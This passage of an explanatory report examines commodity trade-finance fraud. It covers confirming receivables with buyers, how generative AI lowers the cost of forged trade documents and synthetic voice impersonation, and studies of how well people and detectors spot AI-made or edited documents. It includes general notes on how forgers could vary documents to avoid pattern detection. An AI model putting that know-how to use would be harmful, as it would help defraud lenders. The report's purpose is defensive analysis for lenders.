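Even an independent call can mislead if the bank asks the wrong question. Glencore did trade with Radiant World, so it could truthfully have confirmed the relationship to a bank holding a false invoice. The bank needs to ask whether the buyer owes a stated amount on a numbered invoice, whether it will pay that amount into the bank's account, and whether it has promised the money to anyone else. The last question matters because a buyer could honestly confirm one real debt to two lenders.

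The bank also needs an answer from the right person. The Straits Times reports that a Vitol trader confirmed a deal with Radiant World that Vitol now denies. Traders know the deals, but they also depend on good relations with the borrower, so a written answer from the department that would have to make the payment is safer.

A confirmed debt may still come from a trade with no commercial purpose. In Tan (2026), *Commodity-finance risks back in focus amid Radiant World scrutiny*, the commodities lawyer Baldev Bhinder argues that lenders should ask whether the trade, rather than the invoice, is genuine, because companies can arrange trades simply to create invoices to borrow against. For instance, each company in a circular oil trade might truthfully confirm what it owed.

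Confirmation is least useful when the borrower also controls the buyer, or when nobody can find the buyer. Radiant World's balance sheet showed US$1.007 billion due from customers. Bloomberg's analysis found that most of this was supposedly owed by companies that denied owing anything, traders closely related to Radiant World, or obscure firms in the Middle East. Four of these firms, including Milla Sky, accounted for US$329 million. Bloomberg telephoned, emailed and visited them, but only Milla Sky responded. The phone number on one firm's business licence did not connect, and the staff at its registered address, a shared office in Dubai, had not heard of it. A lender that can reach a buyer only through the borrower has no independent way to confirm the debt, and would be wise not to lend against it.

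## What a forgery costs and what generative AI changes

If someone did forge Glencore's reply to Mizuho, the email would have been much easier to fake than the years of real business that made it plausible.

Document fraud has five main costs: making a document, keeping the whole file consistent, supplying corroboration from apparently separate sources, recruiting insiders or agents, and the risk of exposure. Generative AI lowers the first three and does little to reduce the cost of recruitment. It raises the risk of exposure in some ways and lowers it in others. In large commodity frauds, the cost of making the documents was probably never much of an obstacle.

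### The five costs

Forging one document was cheap before generative AI. Online marketplaces sell editable bank statements for under ten dollars, according to *2026 State of Document Fraud* (Burke and Burke, 2026), the annual report of Inscribe, which sells forgery detection. AI can produce a realistic payslip in seconds, but because templates are already so cheap, it saves skill and time more than money. Ordinary software can also be used in very large frauds. IBTimes UK's *Cantor Group Head Arrested Over Alleged $100M Bank Fraud* (2026) describes a US case over nearly US$100 million of loans, in which someone allegedly used a common PDF editor to hide other claims on the properties securing the loans.

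Forging a consistent file takes more work than forging one document, because the invoice, bill of lading and certificates for a cargo must agree on quantities, dates and names. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews what developers say their image generators can do. Current models can render readable text, repeat a layout or logo across many images, and change one part of a page while preserving the rest. The review concludes that agreement between images made from the same reference material is weak corroboration. It does not measure how much work these features save a forger, and there seems to be no good public estimate.

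The file must also agree with facts outside it. The documents for the nonexistent cosmetics shipments that TT Club describes listed a container number that matched no real container. AI can make an invented number look right, but it cannot make the shipment exist. A fraudster can avoid such a mismatch by copying the bill for a real shipment. Michael Howlett, director of the International Maritime Bureau (IMB), told Dann that routine checks on a ship and its cargo can find nothing wrong when the bill is a clone. He was already reporting a "worrying increase" in cloned bills in April 2023, when generative AI was probably too new to explain much of it.

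AI probably makes the most difference to the emails, websites, company histories and voices that corroborate a document. In November 2026 US prosecutors charged three men over a scheme that allegedly took in more than US$129 million, according to *Three men charged in $130M AI impersonation scheme* (Li, 2026). The men allegedly posed as chief executives and lawyers to get employees to authorise transfers, using AI to mimic executives' voices and sometimes their faces on calls (*Three Men Indicted Over Alleged $129 Million AI Fraud*, IBTimes UK, 2026). *AI-generated fraud* (Hoffman, 2025) describes an employee who sent about US$25 million in 15 transfers after a video call with synthetic versions of her colleagues.

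Both cases involved payments rather than loans, but a synthetic voice could also replace the accomplice who answers the phone number printed on a false invoice. It would not help the fraudster if the bank called a number from its own records, because imitating a Glencore employee does not give him control of Glencore's telephones.

AI does much less to replace insiders and agents. Techies Logistics could print duplicate bills for Prateek Gupta because it was a freight agent with access to the shipping lines' bills. According to Global Trade Review's *Banks warned over “collusion” in trade documents fraud*, the IMB reported in 2024 that importers, exporters and freight forwarders were increasingly colluding on suspicious documents. Howlett called collusion the biggest problem. A forged bill can replace a bribed agent if the bank checks only the paper, but if the bank asks the carrier, the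 fraudster still needs a bill that the carrier will confirm.

The risk of exposure could fall because AI makes it easy to vary documents. In ICC's *Coordinated checks aid fraud detection* (2004), the IMB describes frauds against several banks in which the documents shared many mistakes, which linked the cases once somebody compared them. Lara (2026), in *What does AI-generated document fraud look like in 2026?*, writes that Inscribe's reviewers learn to recognise a template much as they would a person's handwriting. A forger who generates each document afresh may leave no such pattern. Using fewer accomplices also leaves fewer witnesses, and the banks' case against Winson relied partly on a Hin Leong employee's statements. But a better forgery does not stop the supposed buyer from denying the debt, and a fraudster who makes more attempts has more chances to be caught.

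### When a fraud pays

A simple model shows why the price of documents matters for some frauds and not others. With penalties set aside, a fraud pays on average if

*p × L > C*

where *p* is the chance that the lender pays out, *L* is the size of the loan and *C* is the cost of the attempt. The break-even success rate is therefore *C ÷ L*. The model assumes that the fraudster keeps the whole loan.

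Suppose a set of forged documents used to cost US$5,000 and AI cuts this to US$50. These figures, like the others in this example, are illustrative. If the documents are the only cost, the break-even success rates are:

| Cost of the documents | US$20 million cargo | US$20,000 invoice |
|---|---|---|
| US$5,000 | 0.025% (1 in 4,000) | 25% (1 in 4) |
| US$50 | 0.00025% (1 in 400,000) | 0.25% (1 in 400) |

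The rate falls a hundredfold in both columns, but only the fall in the second is likely to change anyone's decision. If 1% of attempts succeed, an attempt on the cargo brings in US$200,000 on average. The lower price raises the fraudster's expected profit from US$195,000 to US$199,950, so anyone willing to attempt the fraud at that price would almost certainly have attempted it at the higher one. An attempt on the invoice brings in only US$200 on average, so the lower price turns an expected loss of US$4,800 into an expected profit of US$150.

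In a large fraud, corroboration also costs more than the documents, so a modest saving on it is worth more than making the documents free. Suppose that setting up companies, paying an agent and completing some honest trades costs another US$500,000. The break-even rate on the cargo is then 2.53% with expensive documents and 2.50% with cheap ones. If AI also saved US$100,000 on corroboration, the rate would fall to 2.0%.

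Penalties matter most for small frauds. If each attempt carries a 1% chance of a punishment that the fraudster would pay US$500,000 to avoid, the expected penalty is US$5,000. The invoice fraud then again needs to succeed about 25% of the time, even with US$50 documents. Cheap forgery therefore favours people who think the police can't reach them, perhaps because they are abroad or using someone else's identity.

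### Does cheaper forgery mean more commodity fraud?

The argument that it does has four premises:

1. Generative AI makes convincing trade documents cheaper.
2. The cost of documents has kept some people from attempting commodity fraud.
3. Those people can meet the other costs of a fraud.
4. Lenders will not improve their checks enough to stop them.

The first premise is true, at least for people who can't forge documents themselves. The second is the most disputed. *Beyond fake invoices* (Bhinder, 2026), an article sponsored by Bhinder's law firm, argues that successful frauds usually recycle real trades because this takes far less work than inventing one. For example, a fraudster can present a paid invoice as unpaid or reuse a photocopied bill of lading. Bhinder, who has spent much of his career on trade finance collapses, writes that these methods do not require "sophisticated forgery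 rings".

The cases mostly support him. The forged nickel receipts had poorly traced signatures, most of Gupta's bills seem to have been genuine, and Hin Leong appears to have reused the papers for a real cargo. The documents in the IMB's 2004 warning contained "large and glaring mistakes", but the banks still did not spot the frauds immediately.

These cases are incomplete evidence, because anyone who gave up on a fraud when the forgery proved too difficult would not appear in court records. But that person would have passed up a chance at millions of dollars because they lacked a few thousand or could not find anyone to hire. This may have happened occasionally, but it was probably uncommon among people who could have obtained the loan.

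The main difficulty with the third premise is that few people could have committed these frauds. Banks lent to Hin Leong after decades of trading, and Trafigura had dealt with Gupta's companies for years before the fraud. A newcomer with perfect documents would still have to persuade a bank to open a large credit line. AI can help fabricate a company's website and directors, but a past relationship with the bank is hard to fake because the bank has its own records.

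The fourth premise depends on which checks lenders use. Better forgeries weaken checks on how a document looks, but not inspections in which a surveyor opens the container. The argument is therefore weak for large loans to established traders, who already had the access they needed and could use genuine documents.

### Where cheaper forgery could matter

If Bhinder is right that fraudsters recycle real trades because inventing one takes too much effort, a tool that reduces the effort should make invented trades more common. AI can keep names and quantities consistent across the documents for a fictitious sale and answer the lender's emails in the supposed buyer's style. This would help people who have no real trade to copy, though they would still need a plausible ship and cargo unless the lender asks only for an invoice.

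Receivables finance often works that way, and the sums can be small. Global Trade Review's *Trade finance’s latest fraud problem* describes a series of smaller alleged frauds that had attracted little attention. All involved receivables finance and targeted non-bank lenders. Ben Arber, who runs the software company Complidata, told Trade Treasury Payments that fraud has affected documentary trade less than factoring (the purchase of unpaid invoices), receivables finance and commodity finance.

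Small loans are vulnerable because a check costs about the same whatever the size of the loan. A lender that charges 10% a year earns about US$500 on a US$20,000 invoice over 90 days, so a US$100 check takes a fifth of its income. On a US$20 million cargo at the same rate, the check would take 0.02%. Fraudsters were exploiting this by 2005, when ICC's *High costs of low value fraud* described a scam that kept each claim just below the amount that triggered routine checks.

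AI makes it cheaper to repeat such a scam. For the price of one US$5,000 attempt, a fraudster could make 100 attempts at US$50 each. If each had an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 63%. The attempts will not be independent if they share a flaw that lenders can recognise, so the fraudster would benefit from varying the documents.

A case in India shows the pattern in consumer lending. Police arrested two brothers who allegedly used AI editing apps to alter other people's identity documents and take out more than 70 online loans, according to Bureau of AI's *Gurugram brothers arrested for allegedly using AI editing tools*. The loans totalled just over 10 million rupees, about 140,000 rupees (very roughly US$1,600) each, and the lenders did not require physical verification. Invoice finance platforms that accept small, unfamiliar borrowers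 could face similar attempts. A bank that lends US$20 million at a time to a few dozen traders is a poor target for mass attempts, because it would notice 100 new applicants.

### How often companies detect AI forgeries

The available figures come from companies that sell fraud detection. They mostly cover identity and consumer-lending documents, and none cover bills of lading or warehouse receipts. Burke and Burke report Inscribe's data from banks and other lenders. Sumsub and Entrust verify people's identities. Cloud, Brovin and Severyukhin report Sumsub's figures in *How identity fraud is changing in the age of AI*, and Entrust reports its own in *Deepfakes, Social Engineering, and Injection Attacks on the Rise* (2025).

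| Company | AI forgeries in 2025 | Other findings |
|---|---|---|
| Inscribe | Under 5% of the fraudulent documents it detected | It flagged about 6% of all documents |
| Sumsub | 2% of fake documents, up from 0% in 2024 | The overall fraud rate fell from 2.6% to 2.2% |
| Entrust | No separate figure | Digital forgeries were 35% of document fraud, and physical counterfeits 47% |

AI forgeries were a small share of detected fakes in 2025, but they were growing quickly. Inscribe's monthly count rose nearly fivefold between May and December. Lara reports a fourfold rise between June 2025 and May 2026, with the highest counts on record in the latest months. Invoices made up 13.9% of the documents that Inscribe flagged as AI-generated, behind bank statements at 23.7%. The invoice share is the most relevant of these figures to trade finance, but an invoice that a small US business sends to a lender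 may have little in common with one for a shipment of iron ore.

Some of the growth may reflect better detection. Inscribe launched its detector for AI-generated documents only in April 2025, and later added new detection methods after changes in the generating tools had caused it to miss some. Better detection might also explain part of Sumsub's rise from 0%. In addition, the companies benefit commercially if their customers worry about AI.

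Inscribe's figures are also hard to reconcile. Since April 2026, AI-generated documents have made up more than 0.1% of the documents it processes each month, and forgeries made from templates are two to three times as common. If the AI share is close to 0.1%, the two together make up at most about 0.4% of documents, far less than the 6% that Inscribe flagged in 2025. Yet Inscribe also reports that most document fraud uses templates. Edited versions of real documents may account for some of the gap. Inscribe considers AI-edited documents the greater risk but cannot yet measure how common they are.

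Sumsub's overall fraud rate fell in the year that AI forgeries appeared in its data. This suggests that some fraudsters were switching tools, but it is not evidence that AI increased the total number of attempts. Entrust's figure for digital forgeries, up from an average of 29% for 2022–2024, is even weaker evidence about AI because it includes forgeries made with ordinary editing software.

The IMB's member banks identified 17.3% more suspicious trade documents in the first quarter of 2025 than a year earlier, according to Cuckney. The increase could reflect more fraud, more checking or both, and the figure is not broken down by whether AI was used.

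### No documented commodity case yet

As of early December 2026, no court, investigator or lender appears to have publicly identified generative AI as the tool used in a commodity finance fraud. Trade Treasury Payments writes that fraudsters can use it to forge bills of lading, but gives no example. Hoffman summarises a paper by a group of young trade bankers that describes an imaginary case in which AI produces a complete set of shipping documents for a nonexistent cargo. The bankers' survey is little evidence of what has happened, because it measured expectations: 49% of trade finance professionals expected AI to lead to more fraud and financial crime in their field, while 22% did not.

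The nearest documented cases are in other fields. *AI, supply chain disruptions are fueling strategic cargo theft* (Snape, 2026) links AI to cargo theft by deception. The OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Bank Documents Used in Fraud and Court Deception* (2026) describes a 27-year-old man in South Korea who used AI to forge bank balance certificates and other documents. He deceived investors, prosecutors and a judge, and avoided detention until a further investigation exposed him. The fraud involved about 320 million won (roughly US$220,000). A forged balance certificate could also help a small trader obtain credit, so the case is relevant to trade finance despite the modest sum.

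The lack of a commodity case is only weak evidence that none has occurred. A court must decide whether a document is false and who is responsible, and it can usually do so without finding out which software made it. Cases also take years. The judgment against Gupta came more than three years after Trafigura opened the containers, so a fraud from 2025 might not reach judgment until 2029. Banks may also say nothing. A member of the fraud working group at ITFA, a trade finance association, notes that they don't typically like to talk about the problem.

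### Where the 1% estimate came from

Articles on trade fraud often state that up to 1% of trade finance transactions are fraudulent. The figure began as an assumption in an October 2022 paper by the International Chamber of Commerce's UK affiliate and MonetaGo, which sells fraud prevention services to lenders. Global Trade Review's *ICC UK urges action on digitisation in “wake-up call” over fraud* sets out the calculation. If even 1% of a US$5 trillion market is susceptible to fraud, US$50 billion is at risk. If 10% of that leads to losses, fraud costs the industry US$5 billion a year.

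The wording became firmer as others repeated it:

- In September 2023, ICC Germany's *Shutting Fraudsters out of Trade* (2023), the paper's second edition, still called the calculation "hypothetical" and said that no public data existed on the total cost. It also tried a 5% loss rate, which halved the annual cost to US$2.5 billion.
- In October 2024, ICC United Kingdom's *Fraud prevention recommendations* (2024) said it was "reasonable to estimate" that 1% of transactions were susceptible to fraud.
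- In November 2025, Gregory (2025), in *Trade finance fraud*, a guide from a company that sells document checks, attributed to the ICC an estimate that "up to 1%" of transactions were potentially fraudulent.
- In 2026, Trade Treasury Payments repeated that version.

"If even 1%" introduces a hypothetical low figure, whereas "up to 1%" sounds like the top of a measured range. "Susceptible" to fraud also became "potentially fraudulent". The last two articles value the suspect transactions at over US$50 billion and annual trade finance at US$25 trillion, but 1% of US$25 trillion is US$250 billion. The US$50 billion figure makes sense only as 1% of the original US$5 trillion market size, which both articles leave out.

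ICC Germany supports the US$5 billion loss figure by pointing to the collapses of Hin Leong, Agritrade and other Singapore companies, where lenders' exposure reached US$6–7 billion. But exposure is not loss, and such a cluster does not happen every year. ICC United Kingdom's *Shutting fraudsters out of trade* cites a Bloomberg estimate that banks' potential losses from trade finance fraud in Singapore totalled US$9.26 billion from 2014 to 2020. That averages about US$1.3 billion a year in one major trading centre, so a worldwide loss of a few billion dollars a year is believable. These figures do not measure the share of transactions that are fraudulent.

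The original assumptions imply that lenders lose 0.1% of the money to fraud each year, and default rates offer another rough check on that figure. FF News' *International Chamber of Commerce Trade Register affirms trade finance’s decade-long low-risk profile* gives average default rates from all causes, for 2008 to 2018, of 0.05% on export letters of credit, 0.37% on import letters of credit and 0.76% on import and export loans. Fraud losses of 0.1% would be plausible for the loans but twice the default rate for export letters of credit, so a single percentage for all of trade finance hides large differences between products. The data came from 25 banks and predate the 2020 collapses, and they would exclude any fraud in which the borrower kept repaying.

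The 1% is best treated as a round number chosen to illustrate a calculation, and it might be too high or too low. It also cannot show whether generative AI has increased fraud, because nobody measured it originally and nobody has measured it since 2022.

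## How well people and software recognise synthetic documents

A lender can look for forgery by examining the page for traces of an image generator, inspecting the inside of a PDF for traces of editing, or comparing what a document states with the other documents in the case file. Researchers have tested people or software on all three tasks, mostly with shop receipts, bank statements and identity documents. In the studies that examined what gave forgeries away, contradictions did so more often than appearance did.

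### Loan reviewers and altered statements

Ren, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?*, hired three people who had worked as underwriters or loan processors, the staff who check loan applicants' documents. The researchers started with 47 of the lead author's genuine bank statements, payslips, tax forms and similar records. AI agents replaced the name, address and identifying numbers with those of three fictitious applicants but left the amounts, dates and balances unchanged. Each reviewer received one applicant's package of 42 to 47 files. The researchers asked them to carry out an ordinary review and note any doubts about authenticity, but did not tell them that the files had been altered.

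The reviewers returned 132 judgements, and the researchers checked each stated concern against the originals.

| Judgement | Number | Concern traceable to the alteration |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 115 | 0 |
| Suspicious | 15 | 12 |
| Insufficient information | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 132 | 14 (10.6%) |

All 14 valid concerns came from mismatched identifiers. Nine involved account numbers that differed within one file, three involved taxpayer numbers that differed between forms, and two involved letters whose account number did not match the accompanying statement. In seven of the 14 cases the reviewer also complained of odd backgrounds or transactions that looked edited, but the genuine statements had the same features. The three remaining concerns were about a large transfer, an empty account and some very small amounts, all of which were in the originals.

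Reviewers noticed contradictions within a document far more often than contradictions between documents. They raised a valid concern about 9 of the 23 files that contained an internal contradiction (39%), but about just 5 of the 78 that contradicted only another file in the package (6%). They raised none about the 31 files without a mismatch. In trade finance, a forger's mistake may be visible only when someone compares the invoice with the bill of lading, a kind of comparison these reviewers seldom made.

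The researchers knowingly left the mismatches in. A forger who removed them might have escaped detection more often, but nobody tested a fully consistent package, and the reviewers might have found other faults in it.

The 10.6% describes the work of three people and is not an estimate for the profession. Each reviewer saw a different package, and the same altered numbers recurred across files, so the 132 judgements were not independent. The packages contained no genuine files, so the study cannot show how often the reviewers would have suspected an honest applicant. Each reviewer earned at most US$30 for a job advertised as one to three hours of work, or roughly one to four minutes a file. A bank officer with US$20 million at stake might check more carefully, although ANZ sometimes paid for nickel within an hour of receiving the forged receipts. The study comes from Scam.ai, which sells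 fraud detection and benefits if human reviewers seem unreliable. The study's lead author, Simiao Ren, co-wrote three of the other papers discussed below, on generated receipts, edited receipts and a comparison of detection methods.

### Recognising generated images

People have some ability to recognise artificial images. For *GPT4o-Receipt*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) collected 935 AI-generated shop receipts and 300 genuine ones. Five general-purpose AI models classified every image. Thirty people rated the images for realism from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted a score of 3 or below as judging the receipt fake.

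| Judge | Generated receipts caught | Genuine receipts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.2% | 7.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.7% | 2.3% |
| People (inferred from ratings) | 77.0% | 12.0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 53.0% | 5.7% |
| Grok 4 | 99.9% | 90.3% |
| LLaMA 4 Scout | 11.4% | 1.7% |

Grok 4 caught almost every fake because it flagged almost every receipt, real or fake. The models tested date from February 2026 or earlier, so current models may do better.

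The human raters gave the generated receipts an average of 2.60 and the genuine ones 4.47, a wider gap than in any model's ratings. Claude still outperformed the human raters because the best clue was arithmetic. Claude reported a subtotal that did not match the items in 97% of the generated receipts, since the image generator had drawn plausible numbers without calculating them. Someone who spends 14 seconds on an image, the median in this study, will not notice that items adding up to $24.74 have a subtotal of $24.99, and the researchers had also asked people to judge only the appearance.

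To estimate the effect of a forger correcting the sums, the researchers discarded every detection that depended on arithmetic alone. Claude's F1 score, which combines the share of fakes caught with the share of alerts that are right, fell only from 0.975 to 0.918, because other errors remained. Some receipts had placeholder addresses such as "Anytown, USA". The result is less reassuring for a bank, because a forger who copies a real warehouse's letterhead also copies the correct address.

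Specialised detectors look for subtler traces that image generators leave, but most were trained on photographs. In *Beyond Natural Images*, Fu, Yan and colleagues (2026) took 545 photographs of documents and 545 of other subjects, and used the same generators to make AI versions of both. They set each of six detectors so that it wrongly flagged 5% of genuine images. The best detector caught 73% of the generated images of other subjects but only 59% of the generated documents. Blank areas of a page seem to hold few traces, and most of the detectors that the researchers tested on separate parts of a page did better where the text was dense.

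The researchers also built a larger test called AIGDoc, with about 27,000 synthetic documents from 13 generation methods. Each part of the test had as many genuine images as synthetic ones, so guessing would give an accuracy of 50%. The best of nine existing detectors averaged 70.2%. A detector that the researchers trained on documents reached 85.3%.

Every detector performed poorly on edits to born-digital documents, which have never been on paper. Invoices that borrowers email to lenders are often born-digital. None of the nine existing detectors scored above 51.1% on these edits. The researchers' own detector scored 65.6% on edits made with one tool and 50.0%, no better than guessing, on edits made with another.

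Other recent results are more encouraging. *Venus-DeFakerOne* (2026) describes a detector that was 95.77% accurate on images from GPT-Image-2, an OpenAI generator that leaves fewer of the small flaws that older detectors rely on. None of the nine existing detectors tested in AIGDoc exceeded 74.2% on that generator. The two tests used different images, so easier images may explain part of the gap. In separate tests on altered documents, DeFakerOne averaged 78.7, compared with 67.4 for the best of three specialist document detectors.

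A practitioner quoted by ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, had "yet to see an AI-generated receipt that would genuinely fool me". But people don't know when a receipt has fooled them, so this experience covers only the fakes that failed. The practitioner argues more convincingly that an organisation is in real trouble only if it habitually approves claims without checking them.

### Finding an edit in a genuine document

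Changing 1,000 tonnes to 10,000 on a bill of lading leaves nearly everything on the page authentic. In *AIForge-Doc*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested similarly small edits by using AI to alter one field, such as a price, date or telephone number, in each of 4,061 receipts and forms. The altered area typically covered 0.9% of the image. They ran three detectors on 812 of the altered documents and their originals.

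The researchers measured performance by AUC, the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen altered document as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1.

- TruFor, a general detector of altered images, scored 0.751. Its developers had reported 0.96 on a standard set of photographs.
- DocTamper, a detector trained on conventional text edits made without AI, scored 0.563. Its developers had reported 0.98 on their own test documents.
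- GPT-4o, a general-purpose AI model from 2024, scored 0.509.

The test was hard because the researchers excluded edits that looked wrong to them and none of the detectors had been trained on AI edits. They released 3,249 of the altered images for others to train on, and the improvement Fu and colleagues got from training on documents suggests this would help. Many of the altered fields were telephone numbers or parts of addresses, which cannot be checked by arithmetic. An altered weight on a bill of lading could be checked against the invoice.

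A PDF offers more evidence than an image of the same page because the file also records how software assembled the page. *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?* reports, for example, that the original holder's name survived in the bookmarks of some payslips and in two filenames, and that no reviewer mentioned it. The reviewers' PDF viewers may not have displayed the bookmarks, but a program could have searched for them.

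*TrustPaper for forged PDF with Issuer Fingerprints* (2026) describes a more systematic check. Software learns from genuine examples how an issuer normally builds its PDFs, then looks for departures from that pattern. The designers tested the software on two invented issuers, with 60 forged documents for each of six kinds of alteration. It also had to allow for innocent changes, because one of the issuers adds an electronic signature after creating the file. A check that treated every later revision as fraud would reject all of that issuer's genuine documents.

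Two invented issuers do not represent the variety of trade documents. A bank could collect enough genuine PDFs from a large shipping line to learn its pattern, but it may see only one or two house bills from a small freight company. The check also requires the issuer's original file. Printing and scanning a document destroys the PDF's structure, and a freight agent may merge or compress genuine files before forwarding them. The method therefore seems better suited to invoices and statements that come straight from the issuer's system than to paper bills of lading or scans of them.

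### Finding contradictions

Software is well suited to the comparisons that the loan reviewers missed, because it can check every number in a file against every other, but someone has to write the rules. *Generation of Programmatic Rules for Document Forgery Detection Using Large Language Models* (Schmidberger, Eberhardinger and colleagues, 2025) describes work with data from a German state police office and a system that checks scanned passports, driving licences and other documents. Experts had written 35 rules for the system. One checks whether the issue date was a working day in the issuing country, and another whether the document number is unique in the database. The most complicated tests whether document numbers correlate with issue dates across all documents of the same type.

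One study tested whether small language models could turn a plain description of a rule into working code. The best success rate was 30% under strict scoring and 50% when one common coding error was ignored. The models could run on a single graphics card, which kept police data in-house. AI models write code much better in late 2026, so writing the code is probably no longer the main difficulty. A bank would still have to decide which rules to apply and what to do when an honest document breaks one.

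A program with simple rules could have caught the repeated container number and the dissolved insurer's certificate in the TT Club's two cases, but it would have needed the other bill for the first and a company register for the second. Comparing only the documents in the file for Prateek Gupta's sample cargo would not have exposed it, because they all agreed. Consistent documents are therefore only weak evidence that a file is genuine, although contradictions are good evidence that something is wrong.

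Ren and colleagues make a similar point about loan applications, and add that honest applicants may have several accounts, old addresses and numbers that institutions mask in different ways. Trade documents also differ for innocent reasons, such as when one abbreviates a company name or includes packaging in a weight and another does not. The study used no genuine loan files, so it does not show how many false alarms a rule about matching identifiers would cause.

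### Would a forged bill of lading fail forensic checks?

Vinogradov (2026), in *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?*, argues that people may overestimate the threat from AI-generated passports and driving licences. He tried several image generators on four tasks: creating a document from nothing, placing a template in a realistic photograph, replacing a portrait and adding text. The results often looked plausible at a glance, but close inspection showed that the generators had smoothed out security patterns, distorted fine text and failed to reproduce the texture of laser engraving or inkjet printing. The study relies on expert judgement of selected examples and does not measure how often the forgeries would be caught.

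Most of his reasons do not apply to an ordinary bill of lading. A passport is hard to imitate because its makers use special materials, inks and printing methods that few people can obtain. A plain bill of lading is text in boxes, often with a logo and a signature, and it may have no hologram or microscopic text to check. An examiner who suspects a passport can compare it with an official specification, but bills of lading have no standard form.

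Garbled text could reveal that any kind of document is synthetic, but it is becoming a less reliable clue. After removing the failures, as a forger presumably would, Wu and colleagues inspected the 812 altered images in their test set and found the text legible and realistic in every one.

Some trade documents have physical security features, such as the watermarks and authenticity stickers on Access World's receipts, but these help only if somebody examines them. Vinogradov acknowledges that blur, compression or low resolution can hide the evidence an examiner needs. A lender that accepts a scan loses most of the protection of special paper, whether the forger used AI or a photocopier.

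None of the studies described here gives results for bills of lading or warehouse receipts, so the reported accuracy rates are only a rough guide to performance on trade documents. A bill of lading, for example, has fewer sums to check than a shop receipt but more text in which a detector might find traces of forgery. *DOCFORGE-BENCH* (Zhao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 detection methods on eight datasets covering altered text, receipts and identity documents. *A Multi-Domain Benchmark for Detecting AI-Generated Text-Rich Images* (2026) notes that most earlier tests focused on pictures of objects and included few images in which text and layout matter most.

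A useful test for banks would mix genuine and forged files from many carriers, include poor scans, and report false alarms separately for each kind of document. Banks hold suitable material, but customer confidentiality makes it hard to share.

### Why most alerts would be false

Tests usually contain far more forgeries than a bank would see. In GPT4o-Receipt, 76% of the images were fake, so a program that labelled every image fake would have been right about three-quarters of the time.

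Suppose instead that a bank receives 10,000 presentations (sets of documents), of which 1%, again a round number, are fraudulent. Suppose also that a detector catches 90% of the fraudulent presentations and wrongly flags 5% of the others.

- Of the 100 fraudulent presentations, it flags 90 and misses 10.
- Of the 9,900 honest ones, it flags 495.
- It therefore raises 585 alerts, of which 90, or about 15%, are right.

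In general, if *p* is the share of presentations that are fraudulent, *d* the share of those that the detector catches and *f* the share of honest ones that it flags, then the share of alerts that are right is

*pd ÷ (pd + (1 − p)f)*

The share of alerts that are correct depends heavily on *p*, the proportion of presentations that are fraudulent. If *p* were only 0.1%, fewer than 2% of alerts would be correct, compared with 67% if *p* were 10%.

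The next table applies the same calculation, with 1% fraud, to error rates from the studies above. It uses those rates unchanged, although detectors would probably perform worse on trade documents.

| Detector | Frauds caught, out of 100 | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative example | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, on receipts | 97 | 693 | 12% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, on receipts | 81 | 228 | 26% |
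| Best detector in the first test by Fu and colleagues | 59 | 495 | 11% |

Gemini caught fewer fakes than Claude, but a larger share of its alerts would be right because it flagged fewer genuine receipts. In the illustrative example, at least half the alerts would be right only if the detector flagged no more than about 0.9% of honest presentations.

An alert that is right only 15% of the time can still be worth having. If following one up costs US$100 and always reveals whether there is fraud, investigating all 585 alerts costs US$58,500, or US$650 for each fraud found. Investigating the other 9,415 presentations would cost another US$941,500 and find the 10 frauds that the detector missed. If each presentation supports a loan of US$20,000, those 10 frauds cost at most US$200,000, so the bank should investigate only the alerts. With loans of US$20 million, they could cost US$200 million,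 and the bank should investigate every presentation. A detector is therefore most useful to lenders that make many small loans. A bank financing large cargoes can afford to confirm every transaction, so it has little reason to skip the check when there is no alert.

The example also overstates the detector's usefulness because it assumes that the detector recognises fraud. The detectors in these studies recognise generated or altered documents, so they would have nothing to detect in a genuine bill that described a container of steel as nickel. If only 20 of the 100 fraudulent presentations included a synthetic document, the detector would catch 18 of those and flag about four of the other 80 by chance. Only about 4% of its alerts would then be for fraudulent presentations. Some of the other alerts might correctly identify AI-made documents that involved no fraud.

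### Checking documents against a letter of credit

A bank may also use AI to decide whether documents comply with a letter of credit, which is separate from deciding whether they are authentic, although one system could do both. Suppose a credit calls for 10,000 tonnes of copper, shipped from Chile by 30 June, with a full set of bills of lading. A compliance program reads the quantity, port and date from each document and compares them with the credit and with one another. If the bill is dated 2 July, the program reports a discrepancy.

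The two kinds of check can give opposite answers about the same file.

| File | Complies with the credit? | Authentic? |
|---|---|---|
| Honest shipment, loaded two days late | No | Yes |
| Invented shipment, with forged papers written to match the credit | Yes | No |

A forger who has seen the letter of credit can copy its terms into every document, while an honest exporter has to report what actually happened, including any late loading. A file with no discrepancies is therefore not especially likely to be genuine, though it may be easy for the bank to pay against. Faster compliance checks could help a forger if bank staff used to notice problems while reading the papers and no longer read them.

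UCP 600 encourages banks to concentrate on compliance, because it requires them to decide from the documents alone and does not hold them responsible for forgeries. An alert from a forgery detector is not a discrepancy in the documents, so a bank that refused to pay because of one would need evidence of fraud if the seller sued. A program that is wrong about most of the files it flags would provide little such evidence.

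A bank buying document-checking software should ask for separate results on compliance and authenticity, because accuracy in reading dates and quantities does not show how many forgeries the software would catch. Ren and colleagues mention two commercial products that screen documents for fraud, including their own company's, but tested neither.

Compliance software can still help with authenticity, because it turns the papers into data that a bank can search. Once the software has read the container number on a house bill, the bank can look for that number in every other file it holds. That search would expose a pair of house bills like those in the TT Club cases, however convincing they looked, if both reached the same bank.

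## Proving who issued a document

As an alternative to looking for faults in forgeries, issuers can mark their genuine documents so that a lender can tell where they came from and whether anyone has altered them. This information, called provenance, doesn't show whether a document's contents are true or whether the document is unique. Cuckney points out that if a bill of lading contains incorrect information when the carrier issues it, storing it on a blockchain (a shared record that is very hard to change) doesn't make it correct.

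The main tool for proving who issued a document is the digital signature, a number that a computer calculates from the document and a secret key. It is different from a scanned handwritten signature.

### How a digital signature works

Suppose a carrier signs a bill for a container holding 25,000 kg of copper. This example uses the method behind RSA, a widely used signature system, but with numbers far too small to be secure.

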